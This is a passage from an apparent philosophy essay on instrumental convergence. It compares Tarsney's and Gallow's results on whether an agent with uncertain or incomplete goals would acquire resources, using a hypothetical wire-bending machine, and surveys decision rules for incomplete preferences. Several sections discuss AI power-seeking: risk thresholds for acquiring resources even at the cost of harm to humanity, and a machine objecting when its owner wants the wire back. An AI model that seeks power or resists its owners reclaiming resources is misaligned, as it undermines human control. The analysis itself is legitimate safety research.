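The proof takes one utility function at a time and uses the random draw only to exclude the uniform functions. We can therefore drop the draw and treat the functions as admissible readings of a single agent. The set of all non-uniform functions is the largest admissible set that an agent with goals could have over those outcomes, and a gain that is unanimous across that set is unanimous across every subset. So Proposition 2 gives a unanimous gain for any agent with incomplete preferences or an indeterminate goal, as long as none of its admissible functions is uniform.

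In calculating u(t), we assume that the agent will later pick the lottery that is best by *u*, which an agent with several admissible functions may not do. The larger plant is worth 0.8 on the paperclip reading only if the machine then aims for paperclips, and likewise for staples. But whatever the machine would have done in the present plant, it could do something better on both readings in the larger one. For example, it could replace chances of 0.5 for paperclips and 0.25 for staples with chances of 0.6 and 0.3.

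### Desires that favour staying

Gallow proves two results that seem to contradict Tarsney's. He considers a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. His Proposition 1 states that if two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires make the first more rational, and infinitely many others make the second more rational.

He proves this by constructing the desires. If acts A and B have different expected consequences, some set of possible results, X, is more likely under A than under B. Suppose that Sia values every result in X at 1 and every other result at 0. The expected utility of each act is then its probability of leading to a result in X, so A is better. Any two numbers would work in place of 1 and 0 as long as the first is higher, so infinitely many desires favour A. Swapping A and B in the argument gives the desires that favour B.

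This still leaves room for a gain that is better on every utility function, because Gallow's acts are single lotteries while Tarsney compares menus. An agent that wants staples prefers aiming for staples in the present plant, which gives a 1/2 chance of staples, to aiming for paperclips in the larger plant, which gives a 0.1 chance, as Gallow's result requires. But if that agent had the larger plant, it would aim for staples there too, with a 0.8 chance of success.

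The two philosophers also agree about one of Gallow's examples, in which Sia has, for each possible world, an act that is certain to bring it about. She also has an uncertain act that might lead to any of these worlds. As Proposition 1 requires, for each certain act there are desires that make the uncertain act better than it. But no desires make the uncertain act better than every certain act, because one of the certain acts guarantees a world she wants most. In Tarsney's terms, the certain acts give Sia absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1, and the uncertain act is a lottery in the interior of that menu.

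The conflict arises over Gallow's Proposition 2, which depends on how much a description of a world includes. In what he calls a small-world decision, different acts could result in the same world. In a grand-world decision, they could not, because a world's description includes which act Sia chose or some other difference between the acts' consequences. Gallow proves that for any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many desires make that act better than every alternative. For example, if Sia values every world in which she performs the act at 1 and all other worlds at 0, the act has an expected utility of 1 and every alternative has 0. In the grand-world version of his example, Sia might choose the uncertain act because she prefers not to know what the future holds.

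In the same way, we can split each of the machine's three outcomes in two, so that a crate of paperclips made after acquiring resources is a different outcome from a crate made after staying. Every lottery that follows from acquiring then gives zero probability to the outcomes that follow from staying, and vice versa. Neither menu contains the other, so neither of Tarsney's propositions applies. A utility function that assigns 1 to every outcome of staying and 0 to every other outcome makes Stay the best option, however much wire is on offer.

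The two sets of results are therefore consistent. Tarsney's results show that a larger menu is better on every utility function that depends only on final outcomes, while Gallow's show that no act is better on every utility function if utility may also depend on the act itself. Tarsney accepts the second point, noting that no goal would be absolutely convergent if agents could have arbitrarily strong aversions to particular kinds of action. He also doubts that absolute power is possible when outcomes are described finely enough.

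So no choice in a grand world can be unanimous unless something limits the admissible set. The case of the machine still holds, because a utility function is not admissible just because someone can write it down. The disagreement between the two philosophers thus comes down to whether any admissible reading of a particular agent's goal includes an aversion to acquiring resources.

### Which differences between outcomes count

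Gallow argues that we should use grand-world decisions to assess the danger from a superintelligence, because real agents face the real world. If Sia most wants to calculate digits of π, we should allow that she might rather keep calculating than pause to repurpose humanity's atoms. This is a good reason to include the act in the description of an outcome, but it does not show that every utility function over such descriptions is a serious candidate.

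*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) examines a similar worry about rational choice, which Broome raised in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Broome's character Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a circle. Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, while staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. If these are two different outcomes, the circle disappears. But splitting outcomes in this way leads to what Broome called the emptiness problem, because anyone could use it to defend any circle of preferences, and the requirement of transitivity would then rule out nothing.

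He proposed two possible solutions. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second allows any distinction between outcomes but requires indifference when the difference gives no rational ground for a preference. Either solution would rule out some aversions to acquiring resources. If the machine would have to steal the wire, the theft is a rational ground for preferring a crate made without it. If the only difference is that an extra coil of wire once stood in the yard, there may be no such ground, in which case a reading that treats the coil as a drawback would be inadmissible.

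This approach works only if the machine's goals are reasonable, which an observer can't take for granted. Mamou disagrees with Broome and defends the view that any consistent set of preferences can be rational. He argues that standard decision theory assumes a description of the options that captures everything relevant to the agent, and that the theory can't determine whether a description is legitimate. Mamou's view is safer for prediction. If the machine cares about coils in the yard, an engineer who leaves them out of the description will predict its behaviour badly, whether or not it ought to care.

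Mamou discusses Dreier's proposal to ask Maurice for a further preference, between mountaineering and staying at home when offered Rome instead. Maurice could never face that choice in practice, because if his options were home and Rome, he was not offered mountaineering. Mamou allows that such a preference may sometimes be evidence, but objects that it is neither necessary nor sufficient to make Maurice rational.

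The engineer needs only evidence, and she can get it from a practical test. She can have wire delivered that the machine did nothing to obtain. If the machine uses the wire but never tries to get more, this suggests that it is averse to the act of acquiring. If it sends the wire back, it may prefer a small plant. If it uses the wire and also orders more whenever it can, she has good grounds for ruling out both explanations.

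The benefit of a resource gain can also outweigh an aversion to acquiring it. Suppose that on the paperclip reading, acquiring the larger plant carries a loss of *k*. With the menus from the example, the larger plant is then worth 0.8 − *k* and the present one 0.5, so acquiring is still better if *k* is less than 0.3. A resource gain can therefore be better on every admissible utility function even in a grand world, provided that the aversion is smaller than the benefit on each of them.

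### How much risk a unanimous gain can bear

Gallow complains that claims about the value of power are uninteresting if they define power as having no downsides, since even birthday candles are useful to have if they have no downsides. He points out that larger menus don't always meet that condition, because an agent has to spend time choosing from them and they may provoke resentment in others. Tarsney replies in part that his results also bear on choices where power has downsides. If a larger menu is strictly better by some utility function, an agent with that function will accept at least a small risk to get it.

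To see how large the risk can be, suppose that an attempt to acquire resources fails with probability *p* and leads to some bad outcome. Acquiring is better than staying by a utility function *u* if

(1 − p) × u(acquire) + p × u(bad) > u(stay).

Rearranging this gives

p < (u(acquire) − u(stay)) / (u(acquire) − u(bad)).

The top of the fraction is the gain over staying, and the bottom is the gain over the bad outcome. An agent with a single utility function accepts the risk when *p* is below this threshold. For the resource gain to be better on every admissible utility function, *p* must be below the smallest of their thresholds.

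Suppose a failed attempt to acquire wire and electricity would shut the plant for good, which has a utility of 0 on both readings. Stay is still (10, 6), and Acquire is (14, 9) if it succeeds. Acquire has the higher expected utility on the paperclip reading if the risk of failure is below 4/14, or about 29%, and on the staple reading if the risk is below 3/9, or about 33%. It is therefore better on both readings only if the risk is below about 29%.

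| Chance of failure | Expected utility of Acquire | Compared with Stay (10, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | (10.5, 6.75) | Better on both readings |
| 30% | (9.8, 6.3) | Worse for paperclips, better for staples |
| 35% | (9.1, 5.85) | Worse on both readings |

Between the two thresholds, the machine prefers neither option. Above the higher threshold, staying is better on every admissible utility function. A machine with a single settled goal would have only one threshold, the probability at which its preference reverses.

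These limits do not depend on how we compare paperclip utility with staple utility. Doubling every number in the staple column makes the threshold 6/18, which is still a third, and adding a constant to every number in the column leaves the differences unchanged.

A larger prize raises the thresholds. If success gave the machine (100, 60) instead of (14, 9), the threshold would be 90% on both readings. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most expected-utility maximisers unless they can already expect something very good without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. The threshold also depends on what the agent already has. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Suppose it is 99.9% sure it has made them, more resources for checking would raise this to 99.99%, and a failed attempt to get those resources would reduce it to zero. Its threshold is then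 0.0009/0.9999, or about 0.09%. The agent would take resources that carried no risk, but a one-in-a-thousand risk of failure would deter it.

### What happens as the admissible set grows

Adding a utility function to the admissible set can never raise the limit on acceptable risk, because the limit is the smallest of the functions' thresholds. If the new function's threshold is lower than all the others, the limit falls to it. Otherwise the limit stays the same.

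Suppose we add a third reading to the machine's two, on which it values paperclips as before but counts the act of acquiring as a loss of 3, whether or not the attempt succeeds. On this reading, Stay is worth 10, success 11 and failure −3. Acquiring is then better than staying only if the chance of failure is below 1/14, so the limit for a gain on every reading falls from about 29% to about 7%. If the loss were 4 or more, acquiring would not be better on this reading even with no risk of failure, so it could not be better on every reading.

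The number of functions in the set matters less than how far apart they are. An equally weighted average of the paperclip and staple functions has a threshold of 3.5/11.5, or about 30%, which is between their two thresholds. The same is true of every weighted average with positive weights, so adding all of them to the set would not change the limit.

In the extreme case, every non-uniform utility function over the three crates is admissible. Suppose that a failed attempt to get the larger plant leaves the crate empty. On the paperclip and staple functions, the attempt is worthwhile if the risk of failure is below 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. The threshold is lowest on the function that rates paperclips and staples equally highly and an empty crate lowest. On that function, the larger plant raises the machine's prospects only from 0.75 to 0.9, so the threshold is 0.15/0.9, or one in six. Trying to acquire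 the larger plant is therefore better on every admissible function as long as the risk of failure is below one in six.

There is no such minimum if failure brings an outcome that neither plant's menu includes, because a utility function can then rate failure as far below everything else as we like. In the original example, if failure were worth −386 on the paperclip reading instead of 0, the threshold would be 4/400, or 1%. Making failure still worse could bring the threshold as close to zero as we liked. If all such functions were admissible, a resource gain without risk would still be better on every one of them, but a gain with any risk of failure would be worse on some.

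A larger admissible set can also mean that the agent has more preferential gaps, since each added function can remove a definite preference but never create one. In *Comparative incompleteness*, Karni and Vierø (2023) propose measures of how incomplete an agent's preferences are, define when one agent's preferences are more incomplete than another's, and design ways to elicit this information that reward truthful answers. It matters to an observer whether the set is large because the agent has many gaps or because the observer has too little evidence to exclude some functions. If the observer includes a function that is not admissible, she will miss some unanimous gains that the agent would take. If she omits an admissible one, she will predict some acquisitions that the agent has no definite preference for.

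The same formula applies when the bad outcome is harm to people. Thorstad describes two ways an agent's goals could lead it to disempower humanity. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives this outcome much less negative value than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of success outweighs the harm. Either could raise the threshold above 1, in which case the agent would prefer acquiring the resources to staying even if the harm were certain. For such a gain to be better on every admissible function, one or the other must hold on each of them. If the harm outweighs the benefit on even one admissible function, the agent has no definite preference for acquiring the resources. Whether it then holds back depends on how it chooses between options that it does not rank.

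## Decision rules for agents with several admissible utility functions

An agent may have to choose between two options that it does not rank. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this "decisional inescapability": an agent may have to choose before it has finished judging its options. To predict its choice, we need to know both its preferences and its decision rule, which determines what it may do given those preferences.

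The rules differ most clearly in how they treat compromises. Suppose the wire-bending machine has a fourth option, Middle, in which it obtains more wire and electricity and also converts a few staple presses into paperclip presses. The options are now Stay (10, 6), Acquire (14, 9), Middle (15, 8) and Tilt (20, 4), with paperclip utility first and staple utility second. Middle is better than Stay under both utility functions, but the machine has no preference between Middle and Acquire, or between Middle and Tilt.

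### Preferences as agreement among utility functions

So far we have derived the machine's preferences from its utility functions. A representation theorem instead starts with an agent's preferences and shows that, under certain conditions, there is a set of utility functions such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility as Y on every function in the set.

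McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) explain in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that three conditions are enough when the number of outcomes is finite. The first is that the agent's preferences are transitive. The second is independence. Suppose one lottery gives X and another gives Y with the same probability, and both otherwise give Z. The agent must rank the lotteries as it ranks X and Y. McCarthy and colleagues note that few people's preferences satisfy this for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar. It is more plausible for lotteries, because a ticket holder gets only one of the prizes rather than a blend. The third condition is continuity. If a mixture of X and Y is better than Z however small the share of X, then Y alone must be at least as good as Z.

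Geometry shows why these conditions work. Exchanging one lottery for another shifts probability between outcomes. By independence, whether a shift is an improvement does not depend on the starting lottery. Scaling an improvement up or down gives another improvement, and so does adding two improvements together. The improvements therefore form a cone, which by continuity includes its own edges. Each utility function makes a flat cut through the space of shifts, separating those that lower expected utility from the rest. We can form any cone of this kind by making enough flat cuts and removing the shifts that lower expected utility. The utility functions that make those cuts are the set we want. If the agent's preferences are complete, one cut is enough.

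The theorem took several decades to reach this form. Aumann's 1962 theory assumed a weaker kind of continuity, and he published a correction in 1964 because one of its theorems was false as stated. McCarthy and colleagues find the idea of representing preferences by several functions already in von Neumann and Morgenstern's work, and cite a 1986 paper by Truman Bewley as perhaps the earliest explicit example in decision theory. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's 2004 theorem uses a stronger continuity condition than the one above. McCarthy and colleagues show that the weaker condition is not enough for that theorem when there are infinitely many prizes.

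The theorem concerns when one option is at least as good as another. One option is strictly preferred to another if it is better on some function in the set and worse on none. The machine would therefore prefer to have the supplier's paperclip tool if it were free, although the tool is not a gain on every function. This distinction does not affect the machine's four options, because no two of them have the same utility on either reading.

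Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. For example, adding a weighted average of the paperclip and staple functions to the machine's set would not change its preferences, because anything that is better on both functions is also better on their average. But some decision rules give different results when we add averages.

*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets the set of utility functions as a family of complete rankings, such as those of a person who is unsure of his future tastes. The rankings must agree for the agent to have a preference. When they disagree, the theorem implies only that the agent has no preference, and does not determine what the agent will do.

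### Maximality

Under maximality, an agent may choose an option unless it prefers another available option. The machine prefers both Acquire and Middle to Stay, so it is not permitted to choose Stay. It may choose Acquire, Middle or Tilt, because no option is better than any of them on both readings.

An agent with complete preferences can look for an option that is at least as good as all the others. An agent with several admissible utility functions may have no such option, in which case a rule that required one would leave it unable to act. Under maximality, the agent may choose any option unless it prefers an available alternative. When the agent has a single utility function, this amounts to maximising expected utility.

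The main argument for maximality is that it uses only the agent's preferences, so it does not require a common scale for paperclips and staples. It also responds sensibly when the agent's values become more definite. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares decision rules for an agent with a set of probability functions and one utility scale, and points out that maximality permits fewer options when the set is smaller. The same is true of a set of utility functions. If later training removed the staple reading, the machine would have to choose Tilt.

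The main objection is that maximality permits too much. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. One of the bets on offer pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. Maximality permits this bet because no other bet has a higher expected payoff at every probability in that range. But the agent can do better by randomizing between two of the other bets, one that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. If it takes the first with probability 20% and the second with probability 80%, its expected payoff is 2.4 whichever way the coin lands.

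Middle has the same weakness. If the machine chose Acquire with probability 82% and Tilt with probability 18%, its expected utility would be 15.08 on the paperclip reading and 8.1 on the staple reading, which is better than Middle on both. Maximality allows Middle because it compares options in pairs and this lottery was not one of the options. If the machine can randomise, the lottery becomes an option and maximality excludes Middle as well.

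### E-admissibility

E-admissibility, which Williams calls Caprice, is a stricter rule that permits an option only if it is best on at least one admissible utility function. The machine may choose Tilt, which is best on the paperclip reading, or Acquire, which is best on the staple reading, but not Middle, which is second on both.

The rule is mainly associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, who denied that an agent always has a single ranking of its values. He argued that people often have to choose before they have balanced conflicting values, and that a rational act then needs to be admissible but not optimal. An agent can follow such a rule without storing a list of utility functions. According to *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006), it is realistic to claim that people are committed to sets of permissible utility functions even if they do not consciously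 represent them. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, defend a related view about uncertainty over values, on which the permissible options are those that maximise expected utility relative to permissible preferences.

The main argument for E-admissibility is that no lottery over the other options can be better than an E-admissible option on every reading. If Tilt is best on the paperclip reading, a lottery over the alternatives averages options that are no better on that reading, so it can't beat Tilt there. The converse also holds for a finite menu if weighted averages of the admissible utility functions count as admissible too. If an option is then best on no function in the set, some lottery over the others beats it on every reading. This is closely related to a 1984 result in game theory by David Pearce. *Decision Theories for Some IPs* (Seidenfeld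 2007) includes that result in its review of these rules.

A defender of Middle could reply that the machine never ends up with 15.08 and 8.1. The lottery leads either to Acquire, which is worse than Middle for paperclips, or to Tilt, which is worse for staples. If the machine faces the choice only once, it may care more about avoiding a lopsided result than about expected utility on each reading. But this reply rejects independence, and the theorem that justified describing the machine by a set of utility functions depends on independence.

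Whether weighted averages of the two utility functions count as admissible can affect which options are E-admissible. Middle is currently not best on any such average, but suppose we raise its paperclip utility from 15 to 16. It still comes second on both original functions. With weights of 0.4 on paperclips and 0.6 on staples, however, its average is 11.2, compared with 11 for Acquire, 10.4 for Tilt and 7.6 for Stay. The improved Middle is therefore E-admissible if that average is an admissible function, and not otherwise.

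For a machine with a preferential gap, the average is admissible because it agrees with all the machine's definite preferences. If a machine's goal is indeterminate, however, the only acceptable readings may be that it is purely a paperclip maker or purely a staple maker. If such a machine followed E-admissibility and sometimes chose the improved Middle, we could infer that it had more than these two readings. We could not infer this from repeated choices between Stay and Tilt, because Tilt is better on some readings and Stay on others whether or not we include averages.

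Troffaes notes that maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are only two options. Both rules allow the machine to choose either Stay or Tilt when it has no other option.

### Worst-case choice

An agent that follows the worst-case rule chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across the admissible functions is highest. These lowest values are 6 for Stay, 9 for Acquire, 8 for Middle and 4 for Tilt, so the machine chooses Acquire. If it can choose only between Stay and Tilt, it chooses Stay.

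Troffaes describes the rule as the best an agent can do in a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities to minimise the agent's expected gain. All the numbers in that game are on one utility scale, so they can be compared to find the lowest. But nothing makes the machine's two scales comparable, and multiplying the staple column by some number can change the machine's choice.

| Staple column multiplied by | Lowest utility of Stay, Acquire, Middle, Tilt | Choice from all four | Choice from Stay and Tilt |
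|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 9, 8, 4 | Acquire | Stay |
| 2 | 10, 14, 15, 8 | Middle | Stay |
| 4 | 10, 14, 15, 16 | Tilt | Tilt |

As the multiplier rises, the staple utility of most options comes to exceed their paperclip utility, so the rule compares those options by paperclip utility alone. To predict a machine that follows this rule, an observer therefore has to know the two readings and how the machine puts them on one scale.

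One solution is to measure every option by its gain or loss relative to Stay. Stay then becomes (0, 0), Acquire (4, 3), Middle (5, 2) and Tilt (10, −2). Tilt's lowest number is negative however we rescale either utility function, so the machine will never choose it over Stay. It will leave Stay only for an option that scores higher on both utility functions. The choice between Acquire and Middle still depends on the units, since the machine will choose Middle if we multiply the staple gains by more than 2.

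Even with a common scale, the worst-case rule has disadvantages. In Troffaes's coin example, it selects the sure payoff of 2.35, which is not the best option at any of the possible probabilities. Troffaes also notes that the rule usually selects a single option even when the agent knows nothing about the probabilities, so its recommendation may not reflect definite beliefs. This does make the rule easy for an observer to test.

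### Interval dominance

Interval dominance excludes an option only if its highest expected utility is below another option's lowest. The machine's expected utilities range from 6 to 10 for Stay, 9 to 14 for Acquire, 8 to 15 for Middle and 4 to 20 for Tilt. The largest minimum is Acquire's 9, and every option's maximum is above that, including Stay's 10, so the rule excludes none of the four.

This result is strange because Acquire is better than Stay on both readings. The rule fails to exclude Stay because it compares Stay's utility on the paperclip reading with Acquire's utility on the staple reading. That comparison requires a common scale, so rescaling one reading can change the outcome. If we double the staple column, Stay's range becomes 10 to 12 and Acquire's 14 to 18, and the rule excludes Stay.

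The advantage of interval dominance is that it saves computation. For *n* options, Troffaes counts 2*n* calculations for interval dominance and *n*² − *n* for maximality, or 200 and 9,900 for a hundred options. If the utility functions share a common scale, every option that maximality permits also survives interval dominance, so an agent can use the quicker rule to discard some options and then apply a stricter rule to the rest. Used alone, interval dominance leaves too many options. Troffaes adds that agents can't combine it with dynamic programming, which greatly speeds up long decision problems by solving them one step at a time.

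A machine that used interval dominance as its only rule could pass up a free resource that would help under every one of its admissible utility functions. This would be a design flaw by the machine's own standards, but an observer who knew only those utility functions could not rule it out.

### Averaging with weights

An agent can also give each function a weight and choose the option with the highest weighted average utility. With equal weights, Stay is worth 8, Acquire and Middle are each worth 11.5, and Tilt is worth 12. The machine chooses Tilt both from the full menu and when its only other option is Stay.

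Averaging the utility functions always gives an answer, apart from ties, and as long as every weight is positive, the agent never passes up a gain that all the utility functions agree on. But averaging also removes the incompleteness it was supposed to handle. The weights set a rate of exchange between the utility functions, which the agent was said not to have, and the weighted average is itself a utility function. An agent that always uses the same weights therefore behaves exactly like an agent with complete preferences.

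Like the column totals, the weights depend on the units of the two scales, so "equal weights" has no fixed meaning. In the original units, the machine switches from Acquire to Tilt when the weight on paperclips exceeds 5/11, or about 45%.

We might try to find a neutral scale by scoring each reading's worst option 0 and its best option 1, but this can make the machine's choice depend on options it would never take. With the original four options, the equally weighted averages are 0.2 for Stay, 0.7 for Acquire, 0.65 for Middle and 0.5 for Tilt, so the machine chooses Acquire. Now suppose it could also burn its staples for fuel, with a utility of 11 on the paperclip reading and −91 on the staple reading. No sensible rule would select this option, since Acquire is better on both readings. But adding it stretches the staple scale so far that the other four options all score at least 0.95 on that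 reading. Acquire's average stays at 0.7 while Tilt's rises to 0.975, so the machine chooses Tilt instead.

### Inertia

Under the inertia rule, which comes from Bewley's work on agents with incomplete beliefs, an agent leaves its current position only for an option that is better on every admissible utility function. If the machine's current position is Stay, it may move to Acquire or Middle but not to Tilt.

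The rule only forbids moves, so a machine that never left Stay would also comply with it. To predict that the machine will move, we have to add maximality's requirement that it not keep an option when it prefers another. The machine must then leave Stay for either Acquire or Middle, both of which involve taking more wire and electricity.

Unlike averaging or worst-case choice, inertia does not require the admissible utility functions to share a common scale. The agent leaves its current position only for an option that is better according to every one of these functions, so no series of such moves can leave it worse off according to any of them.

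The drawback is that the agent may turn down a very attractive offer because of a tiny loss. From Stay, it would refuse an option worth (1000, 5.99). The rule also makes the agent's behaviour depend on where it starts. A machine that starts at Tilt will stay there even if someone offers it Acquire, because Acquire is worse for paperclips. Two machines with the same utility functions and menus can therefore settle permanently on different options.

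Inertia also protects resources that the agent already has. Suppose the machine has moved to Acquire and the owner wants the extra wire back. Taking the machine back to Stay would leave it worse off on both readings, so almost any sensible rule would have it object. But suppose the owner offers to convert the machine's staple presses in exchange for the wire, which would move the machine to Tilt (20, 4). Under maximality or E-admissibility, the machine may accept this trade, and with equal weights it will. Under inertia, it refuses. The owner can recover the wire only by offering something worth more than 14 on the paperclip reading and more than 9 on the staple reading. Before the machine acquired the wire, an offer only had to exceed 10 and 6.

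Inertia may therefore seem reassuring when an agent has few resources, since the agent refuses to acquire more if doing so would be worse according to at least one of its utility functions. But once the agent has more resources, the same rule makes it hard to get the agent to trade them away.

The rule also doesn't specify what counts as the current position. If the machine's wire contract expires next week, its current position could be having the wire or being about to lose it. On the first view, the machine compares every offer with Acquire. On the second, doing nothing leads back to Stay, so it compares every offer with Stay and will accept less in return for the wire. An observer would have to find out which comparison the machine makes.

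### Predictions under each rule

Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents an impossibility result for choices with uncertain and possibly incommensurable outcomes. A handful of constraints each seem plausible, but no decision theory for such choices can satisfy them all. Someone designing a machine therefore has to decide which constraint to give up, while someone predicting its behavior needs to know which rule it follows.

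| Rule | Choice from all four options | Choice from Stay and Tilt | Needs a common scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Acquire, Middle or Tilt | Either | No |
| E-admissibility | Acquire or Tilt | Either | No |
| Worst-case choice | Acquire | Stay | Yes |
| Interval dominance | Any of the four | Either | Yes |
| Inertia, starting from Stay | Acquire or Middle | Stay | No |
| Equally weighted average | Tilt | Tilt | Yes |

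If Stay and Acquire were the only options, all these rules except interval dominance would lead the machine to choose Acquire. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that worst-case choice, maximality and E-admissibility all exclude an option when another has a higher expected utility on every function in the set. Averaging with positive weights does the same, as does inertia if we add that the machine does not keep an option when it prefers another.

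The prediction is weaker when Tilt is also available. Every rule except interval dominance still implies that the machine will leave Stay, but under maximality and E-admissibility it may choose Tilt, which gains it no wire. A unanimous gain therefore lets an observer predict what the machine will give up more reliably than what it will take instead. In this example, only inertia and worst-case choice guarantee that the machine acquires resources, and the guarantee from worst-case choice depends on the scale.

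Maximality and E-admissibility also don't assign probabilities to the options they permit. Predicting how often the machine will choose Tilt requires a further assumption, such as Thornley's proposal that an agent picks at random among the options that maximality permits.

The engineer could identify the machine's rule by observing it choose between Stay and Tilt. If its choice varies between trials, that suggests maximality or E-admissibility, although interval dominance would also allow it. If it always chooses Tilt, it may be averaging, or it may simply be a paperclip maker. If it always chooses Stay, she can start it at Tilt and offer it Stay. A machine that follows inertia will remain at Tilt. A machine that uses the worst-case rule on the original scale will go back to Stay, because 6 is more than 4, but so will a staple maker. To distinguish the worst-case rule from a staple maker,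 she could improve both options enough to quadruple their staple utilities, making Stay (10, 24) and Tilt (20, 16). A machine that uses the worst-case rule would then choose Tilt, because 16 is more than 10, while a staple maker would still choose Stay.

The rules also differ in how much risk the machine will accept to acquire resources. Suppose again that a failed attempt to acquire wire and electricity shuts the plant for good, which has a utility of 0 on both readings, and that the only alternative is Stay.

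| Rule | When the machine attempts to acquire |
|---|---|
| Inertia, starting from Stay | Chance of failure below about 29% |
| Equally weighted average | Chance of failure below about 30% |
| Worst-case choice | Chance of failure below about 33% |
| Maximality or E-admissibility | Must below about 29%, may up to about 33% |
| Interval dominance | Never has to, but may up to about 57% |

Inertia is the most cautious of these rules because the paperclip reading, which has the lower threshold, is enough to rule out the attempt. Worst-case choice accepts as much risk here as a pure staple maker would. The staple numbers are lower than the paperclip numbers for both Stay and a successful attempt, so only the staple reading affects the choice. Multiplying the staple column by 4 would make the paperclip numbers the lower ones and reduce the limit under the worst-case rule to about 29%.

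## Resource gains whose use is uncertain

An agent often acquires a resource before it knows how it will use it. Money, energy and computing power are worth having early partly because the agent doesn't yet know what it will need. So far we have handled this uncertainty by calculating expected utility under each admissible utility function. A puzzle in Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) casts doubt on whether an agent with preferential gaps has to compare options this way. If it doesn't, it may turn down a resource even when acquiring it has higher expected utility under every admissible function.

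### Two crates and a coil of wire

In the puzzle, a coin toss determines which of two opaque boxes contains item A and which contains item B. You have a preferential gap between A and B, and adding a dollar to either would not make you prefer it to the other. You then watch someone put a dollar in the right-hand box. You are clearly permitted to take that box, and the question is whether you are required to.

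The wire-bending machine could face the same choice. Let A be a paperclip press worth (10, 0) and B a staple press worth (0, 10). A supplier tosses a fair coin to decide which of two sealed crates each press goes in, then ties a coil of wire worth (1, 1) to the right-hand crate.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right crate, with wire | (11, 1) | (1, 11) | (6, 6) |
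| Left crate, without wire | (0, 10) | (10, 0) | (5, 5) |

If the coin landed heads, the right crate is better on the paperclip reading and the left crate is better on the staple reading. If it landed tails, the reverse is true. Either way, the machine has no preference between the crates' contents. But the right crate has the higher expected utility on both readings.

Agents that gather general-purpose resources are usually in much the same position. Suppose the plant's orders alternate between paperclips and staples, but the machine doesn't know which comes next. It can fill the next order now, or fetch more wire first and fill the order after that slightly better. The extra wire would help with either product, but fetching it changes which product the machine will make. The machine therefore has to compare making one product with the extra wire to making the other without it. Real orders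 don't alternate so neatly, but acquiring resources takes time and changes an agent's circumstances, so the agent can seldom be sure it will do the same thing with them as it would have done without them.

### The case for taking the wire

Hare favours a theory called prospectism, which is E-admissibility applied to the coherent completions of the agent's preferences, meaning the complete rankings that keep every preference the agent already has. Every completion ranks each press with wire above the same press without it, so every completion favours the right crate. For example, if a completion gives paperclips a weight of *w* and staples a weight of 1 − *w*, the left crate is worth

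0.5 × 10w + 0.5 × 10(1 − w) = 5,

and the right crate is worth 6, whatever *w* is.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2014), reply to two further arguments for taking the dollar. The first is that the dollar is a reason to take the right-hand box, while you know of no reason to take the left-hand one instead. In their counterexample, a person has lost everything in a fire, and a charity tosses a coin to decide how to fill two boxes. If the coin lands heads, the charity puts a voucher for a casual-clothes shop in the left-hand box, a voucher for a suit shop in the right-hand box, and a suit in each. If it lands tails, the charity swaps the vouchers and adds no suits. In both cases it adds a dollar to the right-hand box. The best outcome by far is to have a suit and the casual-clothes voucher, and only the left-hand box can contain both.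 The left-hand box is therefore the better choice, even though each voucher and the suit are as likely to be in one box as in the other and the right-hand box also has the dollar.

The example shows that we can't always count the contents of a box as separate reasons. It does not undermine the argument from expected utility, because a utility function applies to whole outcomes and can give a suit more value when it comes with casual clothes. In the machine's case, the wire is worth the same with either press.

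The second argument compares the puzzle with a simpler one. A coin toss determines whether a single box contains A or B, and you may take the box with or without a dollar. Refusing the dollar would be irrational. The chances of each final outcome are the same as in the original puzzle, so if those chances determine what is permissible, you must take the right-hand box in the original.

Bales and colleagues object that prospectism treats the two puzzles differently when the odds are unequal. With a single box, an agent should take the dollar whatever the odds. With two crates, suppose the right-hand one contains A only if a die lands on six, and B otherwise. It is then worth about (2.7, 9.3) to the machine and the left-hand one about (8.3, 1.7), so prospectism permits either.

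This difference seems defensible. In the single-box puzzle, taking the dollar costs nothing, whereas taking the right crate now costs the machine most of its chance of a paperclip press. If the right crate has a probability *p* of containing that press, it is better on the paperclip reading when

10p + 1 > 10(1 − p),

which means that *p* must be above 45%. On the staple reading, *p* must be below 55%. So a coil worth (1, 1) gives a unanimous gain only if the odds are within five percentage points of even, and a coil worth (2, 2) would widen the margin to ten. Thornley's principle that an agent will not pay to shift probability between outcomes it does not rank would favour the right crate at any odds. Without such a principle, an observer who wants to predict acquisition has to know how far it changes the odds of each use, as well as whether the resource is useful for both.

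### The case for permitting refusal

Bales and colleagues defend a principle they call Competitiveness, on which an act is permissible if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is not worse than that of any alternative. The machine may therefore take the left crate, because it does not prefer the contents of the right crate in either state.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, reaches the same verdict from a claim about the purpose of decision theory. In her example, you have cash to give either to a free meals programme or to an arts programme in a low-income school, and neither gift would be better. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but you have forgotten which is which. A man with a heavy suitcase is walking east, and you could give him a lift. Every admissible value function gives driving east the higher expected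 value. But you know you will do no more good by driving east than by driving west, because the lift is too small a benefit to make either gift better than the other.

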